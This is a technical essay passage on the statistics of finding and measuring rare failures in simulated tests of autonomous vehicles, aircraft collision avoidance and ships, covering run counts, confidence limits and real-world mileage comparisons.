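Measuring distance from failure takes more judgement. Norden and colleagues needed only the shortest time to collision in each run, and counted the run as a failure if this fell below 0.1 seconds. Lee and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point, which is a sensible guide but does not exactly match the definition of a near mid-air collision. Two aircraft 400 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically count as a failure, although they are 410 feet from each other. An aircraft 150 feet directly above another is much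 closer but does not count. A search guided by straight-line distance could therefore rank the safe encounter as nearer to failure than the real one.

Gradients are the hardest to obtain. Compiled software does not normally supply them, though a tester can approximate them by changing one disturbance at a time and rerunning the simulation. In the aircraft study, a pilot's command consists of acceleration, vertical speed and turn rate. Two pilots flying for 50 seconds give 2 × 3 × 50 = 300 numbers, so one approximate gradient would take 301 runs. The result could still mislead, because a tiny change in altitude may switch the instruction from "climb" to "descend" and send the aircraft on a very different path.

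### Small interface, large models

Any program with some randomness and a failure flag can satisfy the basic interface, including the car-following example with its seven possible gaps. Getting informative results takes far more work. Koren and colleagues caution that adaptive stress testing requires accurate models of everyone and everything that acts in the scenario. Unguided sampling also requires such models.

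Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot without radar because CARLA had no model of a radar sensor, although most cars that used OpenPilot had radar to help detect other vehicles. They acknowledged that a car with radar might have avoided some of the simulated crashes. They also left out the feature that switches OpenPilot off when the driver looks away. The interface worked equally well with or without these parts, so the fact that a simulator runs smoothly is no evidence that its models are realistic.

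### Independence, repeatability and the failure check

Even with good models, testers can make the count misleading by running the simulator incorrectly. The usual statistical formulas assume independent runs, so Initialise must clear all memory, including hidden memory. If a collision avoidance system kept its estimates from the previous encounter, one run would influence the next. Parallel processors must also start with different seeds. If 64 processors start with the same seed and each completes 1,000 runs, the tester has 64,000 results but only 1,000 different runs.

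Repeatability means that the same starting state and seeds always produce the same run. Replay and debugging both depend on it, since an engineer who repairs a fault must repeat the failing run to check the repair. Many simulators are not repeatable. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation when CARLA repeated tests with the same initial conditions and history of events. Physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processes can all cause such differences, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026).

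The differences can change a test's result. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that between 1% and 5% of its simulated driving tests gave inconsistent results, depending on the definition of failure. The researchers discarded these tests to get cleaner data. But borderline cases are probably the most likely to switch between pass and fail, and a safety tester would want to keep them.

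OpenPilot needed two changes to make its runs more repeatable. It normally timestamps messages using a real clock, but a simulator may take more or less than a second to calculate one simulated second, so Norden and colleagues connected OpenPilot to the simulator's clock. Its components also normally run in parallel and exchange messages in an order that can vary, so the team forced the control components to run one after another. As a result, the test could no longer reveal faults that depend on message order, which can vary in a real car too.

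Unguided sampling never needs to replay a run, so it can tolerate some unrepeatable variation. But the estimate then includes unintended randomness, and the failure rate might depend on how busy the computer was. Different simulators can also disagree, even when each one is repeatable. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes lane-keeping software that failed on a road in two simulators, Donkey and BeamNG, but passed on the same road in a third, Udacity.

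The failure check can also go wrong. Vatle and colleagues at first counted every collision with the ferry, but in most of them another vessel had rammed the ferry while it was standing still. They did not consider this a fault in the ferry's collision avoidance, so they changed the definition to require that the ferry was moving. The new check removed many irrelevant cases, but it would also miss a ferry that wrongly stopped in another vessel's path. Their definition of a collision also covered any entry into a zone around the other vessel that included a safety margin, so the hulls did not have to touch.

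A simulator can miss failures if it checks for them too seldom. Two airliners flying head-on at a combined speed of 1,600 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot width of the near mid-air collision zone in about 0.6 seconds. Checking their positions only once per second will miss more than a third of such encounters. The ferry simulator updated the vessels' positions every tenth of a second, although the search program acted only once per second.

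### Components that must run together

The parts of a large system often come from different companies, which may supply only compiled models to protect their designs. Co-simulation runs these models together and passes values between them at set moments, called communication points. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used co-simulation to test a ship's collision avoidance system in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*.

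Each component of their ship is a functional mock-up unit, a package in a standard format that contains a model's code and a description of its inputs and outputs. Separate units represent the hull, engine, rudder, autopilot, wind and current, among other things. A program called the orchestrator lets each unit calculate up to the next communication point and then passes on the results:

u(tᵢ) = L y(tᵢ).

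Here y is the list of all outputs at time tᵢ, u is the list of all inputs, and the matrix L records which output feeds which input. The collision avoidance unit, for example, receives the autopilot's rudder command and the speed controller's throttle command. If there is no threat, it passes them on unchanged. Otherwise it commands half throttle and a fixed turn to starboard. Whether this prevents a collision depends on how quickly the engine, rudder and hull respond, so a test of the unit alone could not show whether it does.

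Between communication points, every unit uses old information, and a delay of a few seconds can change the outcome. In one of the ferry collisions that Vatle and colleagues found, the ferry's planner had last updated its information about the other vessels at 52 seconds. One of them was turning rapidly and blocked the ferry's escape route at 55.6 seconds, just before the next update. The real planner updates only every four seconds, so this delay belonged in the simulation. A similar delay caused only by widely spaced communication points would produce false failures or hide real ones.

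Sitorus and colleagues wrapped all the units in the same three operations, with some adjustments. Their Step varies in length, running until the run ends or one of two other ships comes within 300 metres of its next waypoint, when the search program can choose a new waypoint. IsTerminal returns one value for whether the run has ended and another for whether it ended in failure. A run counts as a failure if the ship under test collides with another ship or strays too far from its route for too long. It ends without a failure if the ship reaches its destination or the other two ships collide with each other.

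The search program had access to positions, speeds and some commands, but not the units' internal states. Sitorus and colleagues expected a memory of earlier observations to help make up for this. Averaged over five training runs, the version with memory caused collisions in 66.8% of 100 traffic situations, compared with 65.2% for a similar version without memory. The results without memory ranged from 58% to 71%, so the difference could easily be chance. Training runs with memory took more than five days on average, using 64 processor cores.

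The modular design let the team easily replace just the collision avoidance system with a version that turned to port instead of starboard. The share of situations in which a trained search program caused a collision then fell from 68% to 19%. The drop does not mean that turning to port is safer, because the program had learned to exploit turns to starboard. After further training against both versions, it caused collisions in 55% of situations. These percentages are not failure probabilities, because the other ships were steering towards a collision. To estimate those, the team would need a model of how often real ships take such courses.

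## How many runs does it take to meet a rare failure?

Unguided sampling needs 1/p runs, on average, to find a failure of probability p, though any one test may need far fewer or far more. Depending on the simulator, these runs can take anywhere from minutes to centuries.

### The wait for a first failure

A single run ends safely with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all N of them end safely with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure in N runs is

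1 − (1 − p)^N.

A short argument gives the average wait. Let W be the mean number of runs up to and including the first failure. The tester always has to carry out one run. With probability 1 − p that run ends safely, and the tester is back at the start, with W more runs to expect. Therefore

W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p.

In the six-second car-following example, six hard brakes in a row cause a collision and p is one in a million, so the mean wait is 1,000,000 runs. To find the number of runs N that gives a chance q of at least one failure, we set the first formula equal to q and solve for N. For small p, N is very close to −ln(1 − q)/p, where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, we need about 693,000 runs for an even chance of a collision and about 3.0 million for a 95% chance.

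The median of 693,000 runs is below the mean because a few very long waits pull the mean up. After a million runs, there is still a 37% chance that the tester has seen no collision. Because the runs are independent, the expected wait after a million safe runs is another million.

Warner and colleagues tested a self-driving truck in 2,000 unguided runs without a collision. By the same formula, if the true failure probability in their scenario were one in 10,000, that many runs would produce no collision 82% of the time. Testers seldom know p in advance, so they usually can't predict how many runs they will need.

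### Why sequences make failures rare

In the car example, each extra unit of distance between the cars means that a collision requires one more hard brake. Each hard brake has a probability of 0.1, so the extra unit makes a collision ten times less likely, and finding one takes ten times as many runs on average. If the following car kept a gap of seven units instead of six, finding a collision with seven-second runs would take an average of ten million runs. With a gap of eight units and eight-second runs, it would take 100 million.

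Many real failures also develop in steps. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, López and Azarbahram (2026) study wireless networks in which service first degrades, then falls below an acceptable level and finally fails to recover in time. The failure probability is the product of the chances of moving from each stage to the next, so a failure can be rare even when no single transition is. If a failure required four transitions, each with a chance of one in 20, it would occur on average in one run out of 160,000.

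Each of these chances depends on what has already happened, which can greatly change the result. Suppose the leading driver still brakes hard in 10% of all seconds, but one hard brake follows another with probability 0.5. The probability of six in a row is then 0.1 × 0.5^5, or about 0.003, and the mean wait falls from a million runs to 320. A simulator that drew each second independently would make this failure look about 3,000 times rarer than it is. Lipkis and Agogino warn in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that if a model neglects even a small correlation between time steps, a real failure mode can become impossible to discover.

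### The length of a run

Longer runs give a failure more opportunities to occur. In the original car example, with independent braking, a 12-second run has a 6.4 in a million chance of failing. For a 60-second run, the chance is about 50 in a million, so it takes about 20,000 runs on average to see the first failure.

That is far below the million runs of the six-second version, but each run is ten times longer. The 60-second runs need about 1.2 million seconds of simulated time to produce a collision, and the six-second runs need six million. Short runs are less efficient here because each one starts with the full gap restored, which interrupts any sequence of brakes that might have continued. Comparing two tests by number of runs alone can therefore be misleading.

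The number of runs needed also depends on the starting situations. At the official failure rates for ACAS X that Lee and colleagues reproduce, it takes about 5,900 runs on average to meet a near mid-air collision with one set of encounters and 53 with another.

### Finding a particular failure

A tester who has found one kind of failure may still need many more runs to find the others. Suppose a system has two failure modes, with probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in ten million per run. The first failure occurs after about 10,000 runs on average, and it almost certainly belongs to the common mode. The rare mode takes ten million runs on average to occur, and by then the common one will have occurred about 1,000 times. A tester who stopped after 100 failures would have less than a 10% chance of having seen the rare mode.

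Seeing every failure mode takes more runs than seeing just one, even when the modes are equally likely. If a pendulum falls with probability p in each run, and falls left as often as right, the first fall takes 1/p runs on average. A fall to the other side has probability p/2, so it takes another 2/p runs on average. Seeing both therefore takes three times as many runs as seeing one.

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) describes an experiment in which a simulated car approaches a pedestrian at a crossing, with random errors in the car's measurements and random changes in the pedestrian's movement. In 20,000 unguided runs, the failure rate was 5 in 10,000, or ten collisions. All came from one failure mode, in which the pedestrian crossed almost normally while sensor errors misled the car.

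A guided method that used gradients also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed course. In the most extreme cases, the car had stopped in front of the crossing and the pedestrian walked into it. Delecki and colleagues accept that such a collision may reveal little about the safety of the car's controller, though it raises the question of who is to blame.

A failure mode that contributes a thousandth of p hardly affects an estimate of p, but it matters more to an engineer who is repairing the system. Once the common fault in the two-mode example is fixed, the rare mode makes up all the remaining risk, and the average number of runs needed to find the next failure rises from 10,000 to ten million. A rare mode may also cause more severe accidents, or it may be less rare than the disturbance model implies.

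### Does a large state space lengthen the wait?

Researchers often cite the size of the system as a reason random testing finds so few failures. Lee and colleagues list the size and complexity of the state space, the rarity of failures, and the huge number of possible sequences. Lipkis and Agogino write that Monte Carlo sampling often fails on large, complex systems because it can cover only a very small fraction of the possible outcomes.

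In unguided sampling, the waiting time depends on p, the probability that a run fails, and not on the number of possible states, so it is misleading to blame a long wait on the number of states. If a programmer added the colour of every parked car to a driving simulator, the number of possible states would grow enormously. But if the driving software ignored colour, p would stay the same, and so would the wait.

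Lipkis and Agogino's test problem shows that unguided sampling can have almost no chance of finding a failure, even in a tiny model. A small aircraft approaches a runway slightly to one side of the centre line, and ten random gusts then push it left or right while it does nothing to correct its course. Two numbers describe its position, and a run fails if the aircraft lands more than one unit from the centre line.

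The starting error and the gusts all follow bell-shaped normal distributions, so their variances add up:

0.1² + 10 × 0.03² = 0.019.

The standard deviation of the landing position is the square root of this, about 0.138, so the failure threshold is 7.25 standard deviations from the centre. The probability of landing beyond it on either side is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, so it takes about 2.5 trillion runs on average to see one failure.

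If the threshold moves to half a unit, with the same states and gusts, it is 3.6 standard deviations from the centre. A failure then occurs about once in 3,500 runs, which is some 700 million times fewer runs per failure than before.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* about a related quantity, the number of runs needed to estimate p with a given relative accuracy. With unguided sampling, this number grows in proportion to 1/p, regardless of how many random variables the model has.

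A large system can still be harder to test. Its failures may require many things to go wrong together, which makes p small, though size alone doesn't determine p. The landing example has a small p without a large state space, and a busy junction full of careless drivers could have a large state space and a high p. A more detailed simulator also usually needs more computation for each step, so every run takes longer.

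The third reason is that, for methods that search for failures instead of waiting for them, each added variable multiplies the combinations the search may have to consider, just as it multiplies the states in an exhaustive check. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, note that it can also affect importance sampling, because the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of variables. This, they say, is why most tests of self-driving vehicles by importance sampling cover only short scenes with few other road users. Switching from unguided to guided sampling may therefore reduce the number of runs needed to find a rare failure, but that number may then grow with the number of variables.

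### From runs to computing time

The total computing time is the number of runs multiplied by the time for one run:

runs × (time to initialise + number of steps × time per step).

Simple simulators can complete a run in about a hundredth of a second. On an ordinary desktop computer, Delecki and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a pendulum in two minutes and 20,000 of the pedestrian crossing in three. Their simulated lunar lander took 13 minutes for 30,000 runs, and its failure rate implies about one hard landing in that many runs.

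More detailed simulators are far slower. The eight million runs in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato and colleagues, 2018) took 231 days of processor time, or about 2.5 seconds each. Warner and colleagues' truck simulations took about 47 seconds each. The table below shows the average time to a first failure at these speeds if the runs are done one at a time.

| Failure probability | 0.01 seconds per run | 2.5 seconds per run | 47 seconds per run |
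|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.7 minutes | 7 hours | 5 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.8 hours | 29 days | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 12 days | 8 years | 150 years |

All these times triple for a 95% chance of meeting a failure. But a simulator that needs very little computation can make even extremely rare failures practical to find. A run of the landing example requires only eleven random numbers and a sum. A computer that completed a million such runs per second would meet a failure after about 29 days on average, even though p is only 4 × 10⁻¹³.

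Comparing systems takes longer than finding a first failure, because an accurate failure rate requires many failures. In *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) reports running simulations for about a month to compare image-recognition models with an accuracy of 99.99%. He says higher precision requires five years with 16 simulations in parallel.

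Unguided sampling is easy to spread over many machines because no run depends on another. With 1,000 processors, the 1.5 years in the table become 13 hours and the 150 years become less than two months. However, the total computation stays the same, and so does most of the cost. Each tenfold reduction in p requires ten times as many processors to keep the elapsed time constant. Adding machines also doesn't shorten an individual run, which matters when each run simulates hours of operation.

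### Random and adversarial tests of learned agents

Uesato and colleagues measured how long it took to find failures in agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards through trial and error. Some agents drove a simulated car, and others controlled a simulated humanoid body. The team tested them first in randomly drawn situations, then with an adversarial method, which selects the situations most likely to cause a failure.

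An adversarial method needs examples of failure to learn from, but a well-trained agent rarely fails. The team therefore used less robust versions of the same agents, which failed more often. They trained a program on these failures to predict which situations were dangerous, then used it to choose situations for testing the final agents. The results below are medians over five agents of each type.

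| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to first failure, adversarial testing | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, adversarial testing | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

Random testing of the humanoid agents would have needed more runs than their training to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure. A developer who used as much computation for testing as for training could therefore have seen no failures and deployed an unsafe agent.

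The adversarial method cut the number of runs by more than it cut the time. It reduced the humanoid runs by a factor of more than 3,000, but the time by a factor of about 770, because each adversarial run took about 11 seconds instead of 2.5. For driving, the factors were 200 and about 150. These savings are still very large, but they depend on the final agent failing in the same kinds of situation as its weaker versions. If a fault appeared only late in training, the program would have no earlier examples to learn from.

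### The "curse of rarity" in driving

Rare failures are also a problem for developers who want a system to learn from them. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) uses "curse of rarity" for situations in which the important events are so improbable that most of the available data contain very little information about them. The article is a commentary with a mathematical theorem and reports no experiment of its own.

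The theorem concerns the training of neural networks. At each step, a program averages over a batch of examples to estimate a gradient, which shows how to adjust the network. Suppose that a fraction 10⁻ʳ of the examples are safety-critical, and that the others contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Each of the others still pushes the estimate up or down at random, which adds noise.

Liu and Feng compare the ordinary average with one that sets the contribution of every uncritical example to zero. They prove that the variance of the ordinary average is at least 10ʳ times as large. If one example in a million is critical, r is six, and the program would need at least a million times as many examples to reach the same precision with the ordinary average.

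The growth they describe as exponential is the same as in the 1/p rule for testing, because r is a logarithm of the rarity and 10ʳ is one divided by the fraction of critical examples. They also attribute the curse to rare events combined with a vast number of variables, although their bound depends only on the rarity.

The theorem assumes that the size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true early in training, when the network's settings are random. It is harder to justify later, once the network handles ordinary traffic well and dangerous situations produce the larger corrections. The proposed remedy, using only critical examples, also requires someone to identify them. Liu and Feng point out in the 2022 version that crashes alone may not be enough, because a network also needs near misses to learn which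 actions prevent a crash.

Liu and Feng say that in the data for self-driving vehicles' perception software, ordinary data often outnumbers safety-critical data by more than a million to one. The usual methods for unbalanced training data handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to one. Misidentifying an object in one camera frame may do no harm, but the same error in many consecutive frames can cause a crash and is much less likely to appear in the data.

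Liu and Feng cite earlier research to argue that evaluating the safety of self-driving vehicles would take hundreds of millions of miles, which they call impractical. In the 2022 version of their paper, they put the average for human drivers at about 100 million miles per fatality. One vehicle driving nonstop at 60 miles per hour would need 190 years to cover that distance. Such distances are a serious obstacle on the road but less of one in simulation, where Waymo already reports billions of miles.

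The wait for a fatality would be even longer with safer vehicles. According to the 2022 version, some commentators want self-driving vehicles to be up to 100 times safer than human drivers. A vehicle that met this standard would average ten billion miles per fatality. Any change to its software could also alter the failure probability, so developers could not simply add earlier versions' miles to the new version's.

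## How many runs does it take to measure a failure rate, or to show that it is low?

A single failure proves that a system can fail but gives little idea of how often. If a million runs of the car-following example produced one collision, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with any failure probability p between 0.025 and 5.6 in a million. Measuring p to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, or about 100/p runs. Showing only that p is below a certain limit takes far fewer runs, about three divided by the limit, if none of them fails.

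### The relative error of a count

Suppose that N independent runs produce K failures. The obvious estimate of p is the fraction K/N. Each run adds one to K with probability p and otherwise adds nothing, so its contribution has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent runs add up, which gives K a variance of Np(1 − p) and K/N a variance of p(1 − p)/N. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. Dividing it by p gives the relative error:

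√(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(pN)).

When failures are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(pN). Since pN is the expected number of failures, accuracy depends almost entirely on how many failures occur. For a relative error of 10%, the tester needs 100 expected failures, or N = 100/p runs. In the six-second car example, that is 10^8 runs, a hundred times the mean wait for a first collision. A relative error of 1% would take 10^10 runs.

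*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule in powers of ten: estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ with a 10% error takes 10ʳ⁺² runs. In the industrial simulations it discusses, one run can take several days of processor time. Even at one day per run, measuring a failure probability of one in 10,000 this accurately would take about 2,700 years of processor time.

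| Failures counted | Average runs needed in the car example | Relative error | 95% confidence interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 100% | 0.03 to 5.6 times the estimate |
| 10 | 10 million | 32% | 0.48 to 1.8 times the estimate |
| 100 | 100 million | 10% | 0.81 to 1.2 times the estimate |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 3% | 0.94 to 1.06 times the estimate |

When there are many failures, the interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, so a relative error of 10% gives a range of roughly plus or minus 20%. Delecki and colleagues saw ten collisions in 20,000 simulated pedestrian crossings, which gives an interval from 2.4 to 9.2 collisions per 10,000 crossings. This is narrow enough to establish that collisions are rare in the simulator, but too wide to tell whether a change to the car's controller has cut them by a third.

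The formula contains p, which the tester doesn't know. One solution is to keep running simulations until the hundredth failure. The relative error is then about 10% whatever p is, but the tester can't know in advance how many runs the test will take.

### What a clean record supports

Warner and colleagues saw no collisions in 2,000 unguided runs of their self-driving truck. The fraction K/N is then zero, which is an implausible failure probability for a truck in traffic, but the absence of collisions in that many runs does set an upper limit on p.

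The chance of a clean record, (1 − p)^N, falls as p rises. The usual limit is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

For the truck, the limit is 3/2,000, or about one collision in 670 runs. Supporting a limit of one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. Measuring a probability of that size to within 10% takes 100 million runs.

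Testers can choose another confidence level, which changes the limit to 4.6/N at 99% confidence or 0.69/N at 50%. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, the truck's 2,000 runs would support a limit of one in 2,900. Because the same runs give different limits at different confidence levels, a limit means little unless its confidence level is stated.

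"95% confidence" means that if p were at or above the limit, the test would produce no failures at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that p is below the limit. If 1,000 different systems all fail slightly more than once in 100 runs, and a tester runs each one 300 times, about 49 of them will have no failures. The tester will report with 95% confidence that p is below one in 100 for each of these 49 systems, and all 49 reports will be false. To calculate the probability that a particular system meets the limit, the tester would also need to know how common good systems were before the test.

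The test can also reject good systems. Suppose the requirement is a failure probability below one in a million and the tester plans three million runs. A system with half the permitted failure probability has only a 22% chance of completing them without a failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted probability has a 74% chance. If a failure occurs, the tester can extend the test, because one failure in N runs supports an upper limit of 4.7/N on the failure probability, and two support 6.3/N. Restarting the count from zero is not legitimate, because a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one attempt but a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

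### How far a car must drive

Kalra and Paddock applied these formulas to self-driving cars on real roads, treating each mile as a run. In 2013, American drivers caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet is no worse, the fleet would have to drive

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, again at 95% confidence, it would need about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. This is the 100/p rule in another form, since a range of 20% at 95% confidence corresponds to a relative error of about 10%.

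They also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was better than human drivers if its true rate was 20% lower. After five billion miles, it would have only an even chance of a statistically significant result. An 80% chance would require 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the true improvement was only 5%. The table also gives the distances for less severe outcomes.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
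|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. They concluded that developers could not establish safety, at least for deaths and injuries, by test-driving alone before releasing their vehicles. They listed simulation among the methods that could supplement test-driving.

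Ten years later, the fleets are much larger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 51 million more than the 220.6 million it had reported for three months earlier. The imagined fleet would have needed more than two years to drive those 51 million miles.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for humans, a reduction of 82%. That rate implies about 180 injury crashes so far, enough to measure it with a relative error of around 7%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. These figures imply about 58 such crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. Three crashes are far too few to measure a rate accurately, and the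 true rate could be a fifth of the estimate or almost three times as high. But even a rate three times the estimate would be far below the human rate. A large difference takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a small one, and Kalra and Paddock's longest distances assume small differences.

The human benchmark is also uncertain, and driving more miles will not fix that. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a fleet's apparent safety depends heavily on matching locations. Waymo also raises the benchmark because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction has a larger effect on absolute numbers. In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries, based on 841 fewer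 injury crashes. Without the correction, there would be about 510 fewer crashes.

Researchers outside Waymo have found a pattern similar to the one in the company's own published analysis. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. The rate of all police-reportable crashes was 68% lower overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

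Part of the 2016 conclusion is therefore out of date. A company can now gather enough miles in a few years to compare injury rates, and Waymo has done so, but it has not yet done so for deaths. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies, and Waymo's published categories combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the 2013 human average, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing that it was safer, because the result would still be significant with up to two deaths. At its recent pace, Waymo would reach that distance in about a year and a half. If a fleet's death rate equaled the 2013 human average, measuring it to within 20% would still take more than 40 years at that pace.

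Kalra and Paddock's point about timing also holds. Waymo collected these miles by operating a ride service, so it got the evidence after deciding to put the cars on the road. Before that decision, a developer can rely only on a small test fleet, simulation and other kinds of evidence.

### Where unguided simulation has worked

Aviation researchers have measured rare failures with enough unguided simulation runs to satisfy the 100/p rule. Lee and colleagues reproduce official results that compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older collision avoidance system, on the same sets of simulated encounters.

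| Encounter set | Encounters | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, TCAS | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory model | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

If every encounter has the same weight, the number of failures is the number of encounters multiplied by the failure probability. For ACAS X, that would be about 1,040 failures on the Lincoln Laboratory set, with a relative error of 3%, and about 27,000 on the SAVAL set, with an error of 0.6%. But analysts sometimes simulate dangerous types of encounter more often than they occur and give each one a smaller weight to compensate. The number of failures could then be much higher or lower than the product, and the error would also depend on the weights.

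Lee and colleagues also give some results as plain counts, which avoid this problem. In 293,101 encounters, TCAS reversed an instruction 1,029 times, for example by telling a pilot to climb and later to descend. ACAS X did so 556 times. The relative errors are roughly 3% and 4%, so chance cannot plausibly explain a reduction of almost half.

Unguided sampling can produce this many failures because each run starts in an encounter, from positions that Lee and colleagues describe as realistic and likely to lead to a near mid-air collision. The simulator skips the many hours in which an aircraft flies alone, so a failure that is extremely rare per flight hour is much more frequent per run.

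An invented encounter rate shows how much computing this saves. Suppose an aircraft has one such encounter per 1,000 flight hours, and 1.74 in 10,000 encounters end in a near mid-air collision. The rate per flight hour is the product:

0.001 × 0.000174 = 1.74 × 10⁻⁷.

A tester who simulated whole flights would need about 570 million flight hours to measure this rate to within 10%. A tester who starts each run in an encounter needs about 570,000 runs of 50 seconds each, or about 8,000 hours of simulated flight, which is roughly 70,000 times less.

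The tester then has to estimate the encounter rate from radar records or other data on real flights, and any error in it carries over in full to the estimated risk per hour. If the encounter rate is uncertain by 20%, reducing the simulation's relative error from 3% to 1% barely reduces the uncertainty in that risk. The saving also depends on defining "encounter" to cover every situation from which a failure can develop. If two aircraft can reach a near mid-air collision in a way that the encounter model excludes, the simulation will miss it however many runs the tester makes.

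### One failure in a billion hours

The most demanding safety targets are more than 100 times lower than the rate in this example. For failures that could destroy an airliner, aviation authorities aim for a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the 3/N rule, showing such a low rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system running continuously.

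Two papers from 1993 used this to make a general argument about software: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Both concluded that testing could not establish failure rates anywhere near this low.

Redundant software does not remove the need for very long tests. Suppose two teams independently write software for the same task, and tests show that each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected to the assumption of independence, because different programmers can make the same mistake or find the same part of a problem difficult. To check that joint failures are as rare as the calculation implies,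 testers would have to observe the pair for billions of hours.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered Bayesian statistics, in which the tester starts with a probability for each possible value of p and revises it in the light of the results. Suppose every value between zero and one is equally plausible at first. The chance of N clean runs, averaged over all these values, is 1/(N + 1). The chance that M more clean runs will follow is therefore

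(N + 1)/(N + M + 1).

When M equals N, this is almost exactly one half. A tester who has seen 1,000 hours without a failure, and has no other information, can put the probability of another 1,000 failure-free hours at about 50%. That is far too little evidence to be confident of a billion.

Bayesians reply that engineers nearly always have other information. They may have proved parts of the software correct, kept the design simple or used the same components for years. For example, suppose a system either has no dangerous fault or has one that causes failures at an average rate of r per hour, and the engineers want to be 95% sure that there is no fault. If they start out 50% sure, they need about 2.9/r failure-free hours. If earlier evidence lets them start out 90% sure, they need about 0.75/r, roughly a quarter as many.

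When r is 10⁻⁹, a quarter as many hours is still 750 million. No feasible amount of testing makes a difference at that rate, so the engineers would have to be about 95% sure before they began. But r may be much higher, and if they can argue that any fault in so simple a system would cause a failure at least once every 10,000 hours on average, then 7,500 hours of testing are enough. One machine can complete that in less than a year. The disagreement is therefore about whether engineers can justify such claims about faults they have never seen. They may be able to for a short program with a machine-checked proof, but it is much harder for a large neural network, whose rare failures may have no common cause that anyone could describe in advance.

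Simulation partly weakens the 1993 argument because it can run faster than real time and on many computers at once. A thousand computers, each running a simulator 1,000 times faster than real time, would complete three billion simulated hours in about four months. But the results are not reliable evidence about a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour unless the simulator's model of the surroundings includes hazards that occur only once in a billion hours.

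### After a software update

All these calculations assume that p stays the same throughout the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message about Kalra and Paddock's report to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update, which may come weekly, and every change in the surroundings could invalidate previous experience.

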